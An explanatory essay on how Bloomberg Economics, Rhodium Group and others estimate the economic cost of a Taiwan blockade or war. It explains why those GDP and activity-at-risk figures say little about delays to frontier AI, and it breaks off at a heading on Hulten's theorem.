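# Why estimates of the GDP cost of a Taiwan war say little about frontier AI

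## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Taiwan is a self-governing island of 23 million people that China claims. It makes most of the world's most advanced computer processors, and more than a fifth of the world's seaborne trade passed through the strait between the island and the Chinese mainland in 2022. Bloomberg Economics (2026), the research arm of the news and data company Bloomberg, estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of world output.

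One company, with most of its factories in Taiwan, makes nearly all the specialized chips that train and run the most capable AI models. If a war over Taiwan cut world output by a tenth, would AI progress also slow by about a tenth? Answering that requires some terms from national accounting and the chip industry.

### Output, value added and GDP loss

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the money value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. The International Monetary Fund's *Measuring GDP* defines final goods and services as those bought by the end user. Statisticians count only these to avoid counting the same thing twice. For example, they count a loaf of bread but not the flour used to make it.

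Statisticians can also calculate the same total by adding up the value added of every industry, which is the more useful method here. An industry's value added is the value of its output minus the cost of the inputs it bought. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts, gives the example of a firm that makes kayaks out of fiberglass, rubber and aluminum. If the firm sells $1 million of kayaks in a year and spends $600,000 on materials and energy, its value added is $400,000, which covers wages, taxes and profit.

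If the aluminum stops arriving and the firm has no substitute, it loses $1 million in sales, but its own contribution to GDP falls by only $400,000. Whether the other $600,000 is also lost depends on whether the suppliers find other buyers. An estimate of lost sales will therefore be two and a half times as large as an estimate of the kayak maker's lost value added, even though both are correct.

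Economists measure a GDP loss against a baseline, the output the economy would have produced in the same year without the shock. Bloomberg's two numbers, $10.6 trillion and 9.6 percent, imply a baseline of about $110 trillion. A loss against the baseline is different from a fall from one year to the next, though news reports often confuse the two. If the world economy would otherwise have grown by 3 percent, a loss of 9.6 percent against the baseline leaves output about 7 percent below the previous year's.

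GDP is a flow, meaning that it measures what people produce in one year and leaves out the stock of machines, buildings and knowledge they use to produce it. According to the BEA, when a hurricane destroys a factory, statisticians don't deduct the factory's value from GDP. The figures omit the production that stops and count the later rebuilding as investment. Wealth is recorded in a separate account. *GDP in the Future* (Kroese, 2024) cites World Bank estimates that human capital (people's education and health) makes up 64 percent of the world's wealth and physical capital 31 percent.

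The fall in GDP during the first year of a war over Taiwan could understate or overstate the damage to AI. If a missile destroyed a chip factory, years of future production would be lost, but the first year's GDP would reflect only that year's loss. On the other hand, the AI chips already in American data centers would still be there after a war confined to Asia, however far GDP had fallen. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips in total by the end of 2025.

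### Frontier AI and what goes into it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work that produces them. That work draws on compute, algorithms, researchers, electricity and money.

Compute is the computing power available for training, testing and running models. According to Epoch AI, it accounts for 54 to 62 percent of spending at the leading AI companies that give a breakdown. Algorithms are the methods developers use to turn compute into a working model, and a better method gives the same capability with less compute. Researchers find those methods mostly by running experiments, which also require compute. Each chip uses around 1,000 watts of electricity, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centers could draw tens of gigawatts, on the scale of New York State's peak demand. Much of the money for all of this depends on investors who expect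 AI to earn far more later than it does now.

A war would affect these inputs very unevenly. It would directly cut the supply of new chips and might deter investors, but researchers would keep their knowledge.

"A tenth slower" also needs a definition, which is hard to give. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning it has no unit that represents the same amount of improvement at every point on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Even the answer to a simple question can depend on the measure chosen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four metrics, but not in the fourth.

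Measuring the war's effect as a delay avoids most of the difficulty. The delay is how much later the best models reach a given level of capability because of the war. If progress slows to nine-tenths of its old pace, progress that would have taken twelve months takes a little over thirteen. People still have to agree on when a model has reached that level, but not on how many units of capability separate two models.

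The same percentage loss also matters much less for AI compute than for GDP, because AI compute grows much faster. If world GDP grows by about 3 percent a year, a 10 percent shortfall would be catastrophic, returning it to its level some three and a half years earlier. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a 10 percent shortfall sets those sales back by about six weeks, and a 60 percent shortfall sets them back by a year.

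### The accelerator, and where Taiwan comes in

An accelerator is a chip specialized for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Its logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The die is leading-edge logic, meaning that it is made with the most advanced manufacturing processes (at present those with the trade names 3 to 5 nanometers). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked in layers so that they can supply data quickly enough to keep the die busy. Advanced packaging joins the die and the memory into one accelerator, and the main version of it is called CoWoS. HBM comes mostly from South Korea. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the logic dies for accelerators, mostly in Taiwan, and then packages them with the memory that the Korean firms send it. Epoch AI estimates that the die is made roughly 16 weeks before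 the finished chip ships, and packaged about eight weeks before. It also estimates that in late 2025 memory accounted for 63 percent of what chip designers spent on components and the logic die for only 13 or 14 percent, but the die's share of spending understates its importance, because no accelerator can be made without it.

### The scenarios and their headline figures

Bloomberg Economics modeled three scenarios that matter for the comparison with AI and two calmer ones, in which either things stay as they are or China and Taiwan make a lasting peace.

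Heightened tension means friction short of a major crisis. Chinese and Taiwanese forces might collide by accident, or China might slowly extend its control over the waters and airspace around the island. The United States and its allies would respond with somewhat higher tariffs. Bloomberg's analysts consider this the most likely of their five scenarios and estimate that it would reduce world GDP by 0.2 percent in the first year.

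In a blockade, China lands no troops but stops ships and aircraft from reaching or leaving Taiwan. Bloomberg estimates that this would cost 5.3 percent of world GDP in the first year. The estimate assumes, for the sake of comparison, that the blockade lasts the whole year, though Bloomberg's analysts expect that a real one would break down or end much sooner. The 5 percent figure in Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) also comes from Bloomberg, so it is not an independent check.

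War here means a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that draws in the United States, which is the scenario behind the headline estimate of a 9.6 percent loss of GDP. Bloomberg's analysts assume that the fighting stays within the Asia-Pacific region, that neither power strikes the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. They consider a war of a few months plausible but count it as a year. They give no separate GDP figure for an invasion in which the United States doesn't fight, and they expect that Taiwan's defenses would probably collapse quickly in that case.

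"A tenth" is a round number and perhaps too high. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) reports a later Bloomberg Economics estimate that a US-China war would reduce world GDP by "more than 8 percent".

The other widely quoted figure comes from *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specializes in China. Rhodium estimates that a blockade would put "well over two trillion dollars" of economic activity at risk. Activity at risk is the annual trade, revenue and investment exposed to disruption, and Rhodium's analysts say explicitly that they are not estimating a GDP loss. Bloomberg's 5.3 percent comes to nearly $6 trillion on the same baseline as before. Rhodium's analysts leave out second-order effects, sanctions and any military response, and call their total a floor, so their lower figure does not mean they foresee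 a milder blockade.

### Two ways to go wrong

Someone who reads the GDP figure as a forecast for AI could err in either direction.

The GDP figure may understate the damage to AI. Industries that use chips directly account for about a twentieth of the world's value added, according to Bloomberg Economics, so even a severe loss in those industries is a modest percentage of GDP. Frontier AI has no unrelated sectors to dilute the loss. In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, the output of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60 percent while world GDP falls by 5.3 percent. If the output of accelerators fell at least as much as that of smartphones, the percentage shortfall in new AI compute would be more than ten times the shortfall in GDP. Chips are also hard to replace quickly. Chatham House notes that countries can stockpile oil and gas or switch to other fuels, whereas a company that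 changes its source of chips has to alter its software and certify it again.

Bloomberg's analysts concede that a market crash and a slump in investment could add to the costs in their model, since Taiwan's factories would be offline and American markets depend heavily on optimism about AI. *Scared Strait*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), forecasts that financial markets would react first and the real economy more slowly. An AI company could therefore lose its funding before it ran short of chips.

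The figure may also overstate the damage to frontier AI. Much of the 9.6 percent comes from idle car plants, ships stuck in port and the end of trade between the United States and China, and little of that affects whether a laboratory in California can train its next model. A world average also gives too little weight to the United States, where Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI compute has ended up since 2022. Bloomberg puts the GDP loss from a war at 6.6 percent there, compared with 23 percent in South Korea.

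Governments and companies could also direct the remaining chips toward AI. Leonard describes an exercise in which European officials considered how they would handle a halving of Taiwan's chip exports. They were confident that their economies would cope until the delegates representing Taipei and Washington told them that the United States would get all the chips. How much could be redirected to AI depends on the component. The four largest designers of accelerators used only about 12 percent of the world's leading-edge logic in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a great deal of capacity could be diverted from phones and computers. But they already used over 90 percent of the HBM and the CoWoS packaging, so very little of either could be diverted from other users.

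Both errors could occur in the same war. AI companies might get through the first year, which the GDP estimates cover, on chips they already had, then run short in the second and third years because Taiwan had not made the chips they needed to train their next models.

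## How Bloomberg Economics arrives at ten percent

Bloomberg Economics published its estimate of a 9.6 percent loss in February 2026. Its analysts started with the chips the world would lose. They worked out how far production would fall in the industries that use chips, and traced that fall back to those industries' suppliers. They then estimated the effects of lost trade and fear in financial markets, and combined everything into a figure for each country and for the world.

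An earlier version, from January 2024, put the loss at 10.2 percent. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* reprints it with a note on the method. That method differs from the later version's mainly in its data and its treatment of trade.

### From missing chips to idle factories

The analysts sort logic chips into two classes, cutting-edge and less advanced. Based on 2024 production capacity, losing Taiwan would cut the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips by 62 percent and of less advanced ones by 31 percent. In their war scenario, they assume that China also stops exporting chips, which removes another 32 percent of the world's capacity for less advanced logic chips.

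These shares draw partly on *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association. The study estimates that in 2022 Taiwan had 69 percent of the capacity for logic chips newer than 10 nanometers and South Korea had nearly all the rest. It projects that Taiwan's share will fall to 47 percent by 2032, as the American share rises from zero to nearly 30 percent. The study measures capacity in wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, so a wafer of phone processors counts as much as a wafer of AI processors.

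Supply-chain specialists call a part a golden screw if production stops without it. Bloomberg's analysts treat chips as such a part and assume that production falls in line with the missing supply. They apply this assumption to five manufacturing industries: computers, electronics and optical products; electrical equipment; machinery; motor vehicles; and other transport equipment, such as aircraft and ships.

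In a blockade, production falls by the same percentage as the chip supply, which is 60 percent for advanced electronics and 30 percent for sectors that use older chips, such as cars and home electronics. In a war, production outside China falls by 75 percent for advanced electronics and 65 percent for the other sectors. The 65 percent is close to the sum of Taiwan's and China's shares of older chips. The 75 percent implies that about a third of the advanced chips made outside Taiwan are also lost, because of export controls, blocked shipping and the loss of Taiwanese materials and packaging. The analysts assume a shortfall of only 30 percent inside China, since China keeps the chips it no longer exports.

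The golden screw assumption is milder than its name suggests. A car contains many kinds of chip, and if every car needed at least one that only Taiwan makes, a 30 percent shortage could stop every car plant in the world. By cutting output in proportion to the shortage, the analysts instead assume that manufacturers can share out the remaining chips so that 70 percent of the cars still get a full set. They also calculated that if production stopped in every industry that depends on chips, a war would cost more than 15 percent of world GDP.

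Together, these industries produce 5.3 percent of the world's value added, or almost $6 trillion a year. (The GDP loss in a blockade is also 5.3 percent, by coincidence.) In the main war scenario, the chip shortage cuts no industry's output by more than 75 percent, so the industries' own lost value added can't exceed about 4 percent of world GDP. More than half of the headline 9.6 percent loss must come from their suppliers, from trade and from financial markets.

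### How the loss spreads

The analysts use input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other, to trace how the loss spreads to suppliers. The tables come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

Suppose a carmaker sells $100 million of cars a year and spends $60 million of that on metal, parts and services. If missing chips halve its production, its value added falls by $20 million. It also orders $30 million less from its suppliers, who order less from theirs. If none of these suppliers finds another buyer, the value added lost along the whole chain approaches $50 million, the full price of the missing cars.

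In the standard version of this calculation, economists write the table as a matrix A, in which each entry is the amount of one industry's product that goes into a dollar of another's. If d is the list of lost sales to final buyers, the direct suppliers lose Ad, their suppliers lose A²d, and the total loss of output is

d + Ad + A²d + … = (I − A)⁻¹d,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying each industry's lost output by the share of value added in its sales, and adding up the results, gives the fall in GDP.

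The calculation assumes that producers use inputs in fixed proportions and that suppliers can't find other buyers. In practice, a steelmaker that loses its orders from car plants might sell to builders at a lower price, and GDP would then fall by less. The calculation also traces losses only from a stalled factory back to its suppliers, as in the one example Bloomberg's analysts give, where metal output weakens when car production slows. It leaves out the effect on customers who wanted the finished product, which is important for AI.

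### Lost trade and frightened markets

Sanctions reduce trade, and in a war, so do damaged or inaccessible ports. Bloomberg's analysts assume that a war ends all trade between the United States and China, and that America's allies put 50 percent tariffs on their trade with China. In a blockade, they assume tariffs of 50 percent between the United States and China and 25 percent between the allies and China. Under heightened tension, these fall to 25 and 5 percent. China retaliates in proportion in each scenario. The allies include the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Mexico and Australia.

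The tariffs stand in for every kind of economic restriction, including financial sanctions, export bans and limits on investment. That is a reasonable shortcut for total trade, but it doesn't capture governments' bans on specific products, which matter for AI because they make those products unavailable rather than just more expensive.

The analysts assume that ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia lose some of their capacity. They build on a model of world shipping by Verschuur, Koks and Hall (2022), which estimates how much of each trade flow passes through each of 1,380 ports, for 11 industries and about 200 countries and regions. They then work out how the lost exports reduce production in the exporting country.

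This method counts factories' lost exports, but chips are the only input shortage it includes. That may be why the analysts warn that they have left out critical minerals and magnets. China dominates the production of both and would probably ban their export immediately.

The 2024 version handled trade differently. According to the method note in The Day, the analysts fed tariffs and other barriers into a World Trade Organization model. In this general equilibrium model, prices change until supply and demand balance again, so buyers can switch to other sellers.

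Bloomberg Economics models the financial shock with a vector autoregression, a set of equations fitted to past data in which each country's output, share prices and other variables depend on their own recent values and on what happens in other countries. The analysts introduce a sudden jump in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing over the coming month. The jump is five standard deviations in the war scenario and two in the blockade scenario.

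Five standard deviations is about the size of the spike that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That seems mild for a war between the world's two largest economies, since the index rose much higher in 2008 and 2020. The equations are also based only on how economies reacted to past scares, none of which shut down factories that a stock market boom depended on.

### Why the losses don't simply add up

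A single industry can suffer from missing chips and lost exports at once. Bloomberg's analysts count only the larger of the two shocks for each industry, then add up the industries to get GDP.

Suppose that missing chips would cut a country's car production by 65 percent and that closed ports would cut it by 20 percent. The analysts count only the larger loss, 65 percent, instead of adding the two to get 85. Adding them would double-count some cars, because a car that was never built can't also be stranded on a dock. But if closed ports also stop a fifth of the remaining 35 percent, the total loss is 72 percent, so counting only the larger loss makes the estimate slightly too low.

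For makers of advanced electronics, the chip shortage is so severe that lost exports probably add nothing to their losses. Trade matters more for industries such as clothing and chemicals, which use few chips. Nobody can therefore split the 9.6 percent neatly between chips and trade, although the 2024 article in The Day describes missing semiconductors as the biggest source of the loss.

### Two versions and a third figure

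The two versions of the model give similar first-year GDP losses for the world as a whole, measured against the baseline.

| | War, January 2024 | War, February 2026 | Blockade, January 2024 | Blockade, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 10.2% | 9.6% | 5% | 5.3% |
| United States | 6.7% | 6.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| China | 16.7% | 11% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 40% | 12.2% | 12.5% |

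The data and assumptions behind them changed rather more.

| | January 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the OECD data | 2018 | 2022 |
| Chip-using industries' share of world value added | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Cut in advanced electronics, blockade | 60% | 60% |
| Cut in advanced electronics, war | 85% | 75% outside China |
| Cut in sectors using older chips, blockade | 35% | 30% |
| Cut in sectors using older chips, war | 62% | 65% outside China |
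| Chip shortfall in Chinese manufacturing, war | no separate figure | 30% |
| World GDP loss in a war if all chip-using production stops | 14% | above 15% |

The 40 percent loss for Taiwan is an assumption. The analysts based it on other countries' losses in modern wars, which is why it is the same in both versions.

China's estimated loss changed the most, falling from 16.7 to 11 percent. The most likely reason is the new assumption that China would keep its own chips at home, which Bloomberg's analysts say would cushion its industry. China produces roughly a sixth of world output, so this change alone would lower the world figure by about one percentage point. The world figure fell by only 0.6 points, so the estimated damage elsewhere must have grown a little.

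The same organization produced both of the similar totals, and both rest on the golden screw assumption, so they are not independent measurements. According to the 2024 article in The Day, much of the result depends on the scenario assumptions, and the range of uncertainty is wide.

Leonard gives no reason for the lower figure of "more than 8 percent", which appeared in June 2026. Germany's estimated loss is about 14 percent, roughly twice that of the United States or China, which puts China's loss near 7 percent, down from 11 in February. The American loss has hardly changed. The smaller loss in China could account for a large part of the drop, but the analysts haven't explained why they now expect China to lose less. Until they do, "8 to 10 percent" is a fairer summary of their work than 9.6.

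### What could make the estimate too high or too low

According to the method note in The Day, the main uncertainty is how far other factories, workarounds and stockpiles could make up for Taiwan's missing chips. The model does not account for any of them.

Bloomberg's analysts expect chip inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade, so inventories could absorb much of a shortage that lasted a month or two but would make little difference to one that lasted a year.

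New factories wouldn't be ready in time, since Varadarajan and colleagues find that they can take more than five years to bring into operation. Existing factories could produce more or change what they make, within limits. *The chip landscape*, the OECD's survey of the world's chip factories, stresses how little scope there is to substitute one type of chip for another.

Cars are the clearest case in which the estimate looks too high. The Bloomberg Economics report includes sector estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence, the company's industry research arm, which put Taiwan's share of the chips that carmakers need at about 18 percent. If car production fell in proportion, a blockade would reduce it by 18 percent, but the model uses 30 percent for all sectors that depend on older chips. Bloomberg Intelligence adds that electric cars rely heavily on older chips that other countries can replace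 more easily. However, carmakers also need a few advanced chips for automated driving, mainly from TSMC and Samsung, and a missing one could hold up an entire car.

Manufacturers would also put scarce chips into their most profitable products first, so a company that lost half its chips would drop its cheapest models and lose less than half its revenue. In past shortages, companies have often kept producing in ways that a fixed recipe doesn't allow for.

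Other omissions, including critical minerals and a possible slump in AI investment, make the estimate too low. The GDP figure also assumes that Taiwan's chips are spread across products in a way that limits the loss. If many products each needed one irreplaceable Taiwanese chip, the loss would approach the extreme case of more than 15 percent.

The analysts assumed that the war lasts a year, for simplicity and to match their other reports. That assumption could make the estimate too high or too low. If the fighting ended after three months and the chip factories survived, the first-year loss would presumably be much smaller.

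But Bloomberg's analysts also give several reasons why the factories might not survive or might stand idle. Many military targets in Taiwan lie close to economic ones, so even precise strikes could damage chip plants. Cyberattacks or severed undersea cables could disable the utilities the plants need, and engineers might refuse to work under siege. If a blockade left the plants intact but idle for lack of materials, restarting exports could still take months. The chip shortage could therefore last much longer than the war and beyond the year the estimate covers.

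### Where AI sits in the model

The model's chip shortage directly hits little of the AI industry. The five chip-using industries are all branches of manufacturing in the OECD's *harmonised national Input-Output Tables*. The tables put cloud companies and data centers under IT and other information services, and research either there or under professional, scientific and technical activities, depending on who does it. In the model, these services can lose output through weaker orders, lost trade or the financial shock, but not because they can't get chips.

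Bloomberg's estimate does include AI hardware, since accelerators and the servers that contain them belong to computer, electronic and optical equipment. According to a list of international industry codes from the Swiss research firm BAK Economics, that category also includes circuit boards, personal computers, communication equipment and consumer electronics. Bloomberg's analysts name Nvidia, alongside Apple, as a company through which the chip shortage would reach the American economy. They count the lost production and sales of hardware, but not the AI models that would go untrained without it.

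That is mostly correct for a one-year GDP figure. When a cloud company buys a server, statisticians record the purchase as investment, not as an input used up that year. If the server never arrives, investment falls, but the company can keep selling computing time on its existing machines, so its output may hardly change for a year. An AI developer in the same position could keep serving its current models while it lacked the compute to train better ones, and very little of that lost progress would show up in GDP.

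The age of the data reduces AI's weight further. The tables describe the world economy of 2022, but ChatGPT came out at the end of that year and most of the spending on AI data centers came later.

The estimate also relies on a single average for all advanced electronics, which can hide large differences between products like those in the Bloomberg Economics report's sector estimates. In a war, Apple could lose more than 90 percent of its iPhone sales, because only Taiwan makes the processors it needs. Total smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80 percent. Revenue from personal computers would fall by only 30 to 40 percent, since Intel has more than 70 percent of the market for their processors and could fill some of the gap. Accelerators resemble the iPhone far more than the personal computer, because TSMC makes nearly all of their logic dies. A finer classification would help. The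 OECD divides chip capacity into seven ranges according to how advanced the process is, whereas Bloomberg's analysts use two.

The same average cut in chip supply could leave AI developers with almost no new chips or with as many as before. Suppose that accelerators normally take about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic chips, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, and that a blockade cuts the supply of those chips by 60 percent. Accelerator production might fall by 95 percent while production of everything else fell by 55 percent. Or buyers and governments might give accelerators first claim on the remaining logic chips, so that their designers lost none while everyone else lost 68 percent, though packaging and memory would make full protection difficult in practice. The average cut is 60 percent in both cases. The GDP loss would differ somewhat, because a wafer of accelerators is worth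 more than a wafer of phone processors.

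## What Rhodium's two trillion dollars measures

Rhodium Group's analysts published their estimate in December 2022, more than three years before Bloomberg's current one, and its scope was narrower. They estimated how much business would be exposed to disruption on the first day if China halted all trade between Taiwan and the rest of the world. They did not predict how the crisis would develop, so their figure measures the value of the business at risk rather than how much of it would be lost.

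### What goes into the total

The analysts give no exact sum, but the three largest annual flows in their note come to about $2.4 trillion.

| Part of the total | Amount per year | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's trade, except electronics and cars | $565 billion | Value added |
| Companies that depend on Taiwanese chips | Up to $1.6 trillion | Revenue |
| China's trade with the rest of the world | More than $270 billion | Trade |

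Taiwan's total trade in goods and services was $922 billion in 2021, but that figure counts some parts twice, because Taiwanese factories import them and export them again inside finished products. To avoid this, the analysts used an OECD database that tracks the value each country adds. They found that other countries earn $373 billion by selling to Taiwan and Taiwan earns $192 billion by selling abroad, for a total of $565 billion. They left out electronics and cars because their chip calculation covers both.

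The $270 billion comes from a shortage of bank credit. Exporters often ship goods before the buyer pays, and banks lend them money while the goods are in transit. Banks lend between $6.5 trillion and $8 trillion a year this way, supporting as much as a third of world trade. In the global financial crisis, the collapse of this lending accounted for almost a fifth of the fall in trade. Rhodium assumes that in a blockade, credit for trade with China would become at least as scarce as it was then, even without sanctions.

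Rhodium also describes financial holdings at risk, including more than $1 trillion of Chinese bonds and shares that foreigners hold in mainland China and $775 billion of Chinese shares listed in the United States. The two trillion dollars can't include these holdings, because they would push the total past $4 trillion. They are also wealth, not annual activity, so a fall in their price would not in itself reduce GDP.

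### Why the total can't be read as a GDP loss

Two-thirds of the $2.4 trillion is company revenue. As with the kayak maker's lost sales, the lost GDP may be much smaller than the lost revenue.

Suppose a company sells $1 billion of laptops a year. It buys $100 million of chips from Taiwan and $700 million of other parts and services elsewhere, so its value added is $200 million. A blockade cuts off the chips for a year, and the company can't find substitutes. Its revenue at risk is $1 billion. If its other suppliers all find new customers at the same prices, world GDP falls by only $300 million, the value added by the laptop maker and the Taiwanese chip industry (assuming all of the chips' value is added in Taiwan). If none of those suppliers finds a new customer, GDP falls by the whole $1 billion.

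Suppose the blockade also stops $50 million of Taiwanese machine tools, measured in value added. Adding that to the $1 billion of laptops gives $1.05 billion at risk. In that sum, a dollar of machine tools represents a dollar of GDP, but a dollar of laptops may represent only 30 cents. Rhodium's total mixes units in the same way. Dividing it by the $110 trillion of world output in Bloomberg's baseline gives about 2 percent, but that percentage can't be compared with Bloomberg's 5.3 percent for a blockade.

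Rhodium's analysts call their total a minimum, and for activity at risk it probably is one, given how much they left out. The GDP loss could be smaller than that total, because exporters who can no longer sell to Taiwan might sell to someone else, and the analysts accept that some trade could change direction. The loss could also be larger, because they expect the knock-on effects of a chip shortage to add trillions more.

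A flow of $2.4 trillion a year is $200 billion a month, but a one-month blockade wouldn't necessarily cost a twelfth as much as a one-year blockade. In their chapter of the German Marshall Fund report *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), Logan Wright and Charlie Vest of Rhodium argue that the costs of a limited conflict would start low, since companies hold several weeks' worth of chips and already cope with interruptions from typhoons. Costs would rise sharply once investors began to see a full-scale war as likely.

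### The $1.6 trillion and AI

The $1.6 trillion is the only part of the total that deals directly with chips. Rhodium took the annual revenue of industries that use many chips, such as cars, smartphones and computers, and assumed that the share at risk equals the share of its chips that each industry gets from TSMC. It cites estimates that TSMC makes 70 percent of the world's smartphone chipsets and 35 percent of the microcontrollers in cars. An industry with $500 billion in sales that gets 70 percent of its chips from TSMC would have $350 billion at risk.

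This again relies on the golden screw assumption, applied to sales instead of production. The 2021 chip shortage showed that missing chips do stop assembly lines, with European car production falling by about 13 percent that year. But production fell by nearly 20 percent in Germany and more than 25 percent in Italy, so a single proportion can be badly wrong for a particular country or company.

TSMC is also an imperfect stand-in for Taiwan. Counting only TSMC leaves out the island's other chipmakers, which makes the estimate too low. But the count includes chips from TSMC's plants abroad, which a blockade of Taiwan wouldn't close directly, and that error grows as the company expands in Arizona.

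An older estimate by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, also uses revenue. The association calculated that a complete one-year halt to Taiwanese chip production would cost Taiwanese companies $42 billion in revenue and electronics makers up to $500 billion (Taipei Times, 2021), so each dollar of missing chips would cost device makers up to about $12 in sales. Rhodium's figure is three times as large, partly because it includes the car industry, whose sales are several times those of the smartphone industry.

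AI probably accounts for very little of the $1.6 trillion. Rhodium's note came out two weeks after ChatGPT, and its analysts mention high-end graphics processors only as components of PCs and servers. Accelerator sales have multiplied since then, so the same calculation with current data would show more revenue at risk. Other inputs have changed in ways that would lower the estimate. The note gives Taiwan 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, while Wright and Vest put its share of leading-edge capacity in 2025 at around 60 percent. That lower average does little to reduce AI developers' exposure, because their accelerators still depend on TSMC.

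But updating the data would not make the method suitable for AI developers. A phone maker needs a new processor for every phone it sells, whereas an AI company can keep earning money from the accelerators it already has. Analysts who treated an AI company's revenue like a phone maker's would probably overstate its first-year losses, and they still would not have measured the delay to its next model.

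The effect on frontier AI belongs with the losses that Rhodium's analysts describe but don't count. The analysts point out that industries such as e-commerce, logistics and entertainment depend on equipment containing Taiwanese chips, even though their own products don't contain chips. AI developers are in the same position but have a much greater need for new equipment. The analysts call the full effects of a shortage of these chips "incalculable".

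### Other figures of two or three trillion

Several similar totals circulate alongside Rhodium's, and news reports often describe all of them as losses.

In November 2022, a month before the public note, the financial news site investingLive (2022) reported that the US State Department had commissioned research from Rhodium on a Chinese blockade and shared it with US allies. Six people familiar with the research said it found $2.5 trillion in "economic losses". The parts of the public note add up to almost the same sum, or to just over $2.5 trillion with the $100 billion a year that China invests and lends abroad. The research and the note are probably versions of one analysis, in which case the $2.5 trillion is also activity at risk. The headline of Fox Business' *Blockade of Taiwan by China could cost world economy over $2 trillion* likewise presents the activity at risk in the public note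 as a cost.

The $3 trillion figure concerns sanctions. In June 2023, Rhodium and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, studied what might happen if the G7 group of rich democracies cut China's central bank and four largest commercial banks off from the dollar system. *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis* estimates that this would put at least $3 trillion in trade and financial flows at immediate risk.

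That number starts from China's trade, which comes to $6.8 trillion a year, and the investment and income flows that its banks handle, which add about $1.1 trillion. Chinese banks don't systematically disclose how much of this each one settles, so the report assumes that the four largest handle a share equal to their share of the banking sector's foreign assets. It puts the four banks' foreign assets at around $586 billion of the sector's $1.5 trillion, or 39 percent, and 39 percent of $7.9 trillion is about $3.1 trillion.

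The analysts call this estimate rough and probably an undercount of the flows at risk. But it is even further from a GDP loss than the blockade figure, since Chinese companies could eventually move their payments to other banks and carry on trading. It also does not include the effects of a chip shortage. Magnier's South China Morning Post article, *Sanctions against China in case of a Taiwan war*, nevertheless reported it as a $3 trillion "toll" on the global economy.

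CSIS's *Disruptions to Trade in the Taiwan Strait Would Severely Impact China's Economy* estimates that $2.45 trillion of goods passed through the strait in 2022, which is close to Rhodium's total only by coincidence. The CSIS figure is the value of the cargo in an ordinary year, and much of that cargo could take another route. Wright and Vest find that sailing east of Taiwan would add only a little to the fuel costs of ships bound for other ports in Northeast Asia.

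Wright and Vest write that a 2023 Rhodium study put the "cost" of a limited escalation at $2 trillion to $3 trillion or more, and they cite the sanctions report. Their chapter makes no new estimate of the global damage, and the range seems to combine the blockade figure with the sanctions figure, although the two describe different events. When the Taipei Times (2026) covered the chapter, it described the range as economic losses for China, although it was an estimate of the world's exposure and no one had redone the calculation.

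### Estimates of lost output and higher prices

A confidential study for the Semiconductor Industry Association does estimate lost output, and its estimated losses are larger than Bloomberg's. The consulting firm McKinsey did the study in 2022, after White House officials urged chip executives to examine their dependence on Taiwan. The New York Times obtained it, and Mickle reported its findings in 2026 in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. If Taiwan's chip factories stopped, American output would fall by 11 percent, or $2.5 trillion, and Chinese output by 16 percent, or $2.8 trillion.

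The American loss happens to equal the State Department figure, but it measures lost output in a single country, while the State Department figure almost certainly measures activity at risk around the world. McKinsey's 11 percent is more than three times Bloomberg's estimate for the United States in a blockade and well above Bloomberg's estimate for a war. Mickle reports McKinsey's results but not the method, so outsiders can't tell whether McKinsey assumed less substitution between chips or more damage to other industries. McKinsey's consultants also found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips for several months, whereas Bloomberg's analysts expect inventories to last only weeks.

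The research organization RAND made a much earlier estimate in 2016. A speaker on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, recalls that RAND estimated China's GDP would fall by 25 to 35 percent in a year-long war with the United States. The speaker doubts that anyone has estimated the GDP effect well, because such a war lies far outside the historical data that economists use to fit their models. That criticism also applies to Bloomberg's and McKinsey's figures.

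Lin Jones and other staff at the US International Trade Commission looked at prices instead, in a working paper summarized by ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank. Taiwan makes 44 percent of the logic chips the United States imports, and a major disruption would raise the price American manufacturers pay for logic chips by 59 percent. American chip factories could increase their output by 5 percent at most, because they have little spare capacity.

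AI companies could easily afford a price rise of that size. The logic die is a small part of an accelerator's component costs, so a 59 percent increase in its price would raise those costs by only about 8 percent. Being unable to buy dies at any price would hurt the companies far more, and an average price for all logic chips can't indicate how likely that is.

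## Why losing a vital input can barely register in GDP

An industry can have tiny sales and still supply something that another industry can't work without. Economists have a standard rule that estimates how far GDP falls when an industry gets into trouble only from how much that industry sells. By that rule, losing the chips behind frontier AI would hardly affect GDP.

### Hulten's theorem

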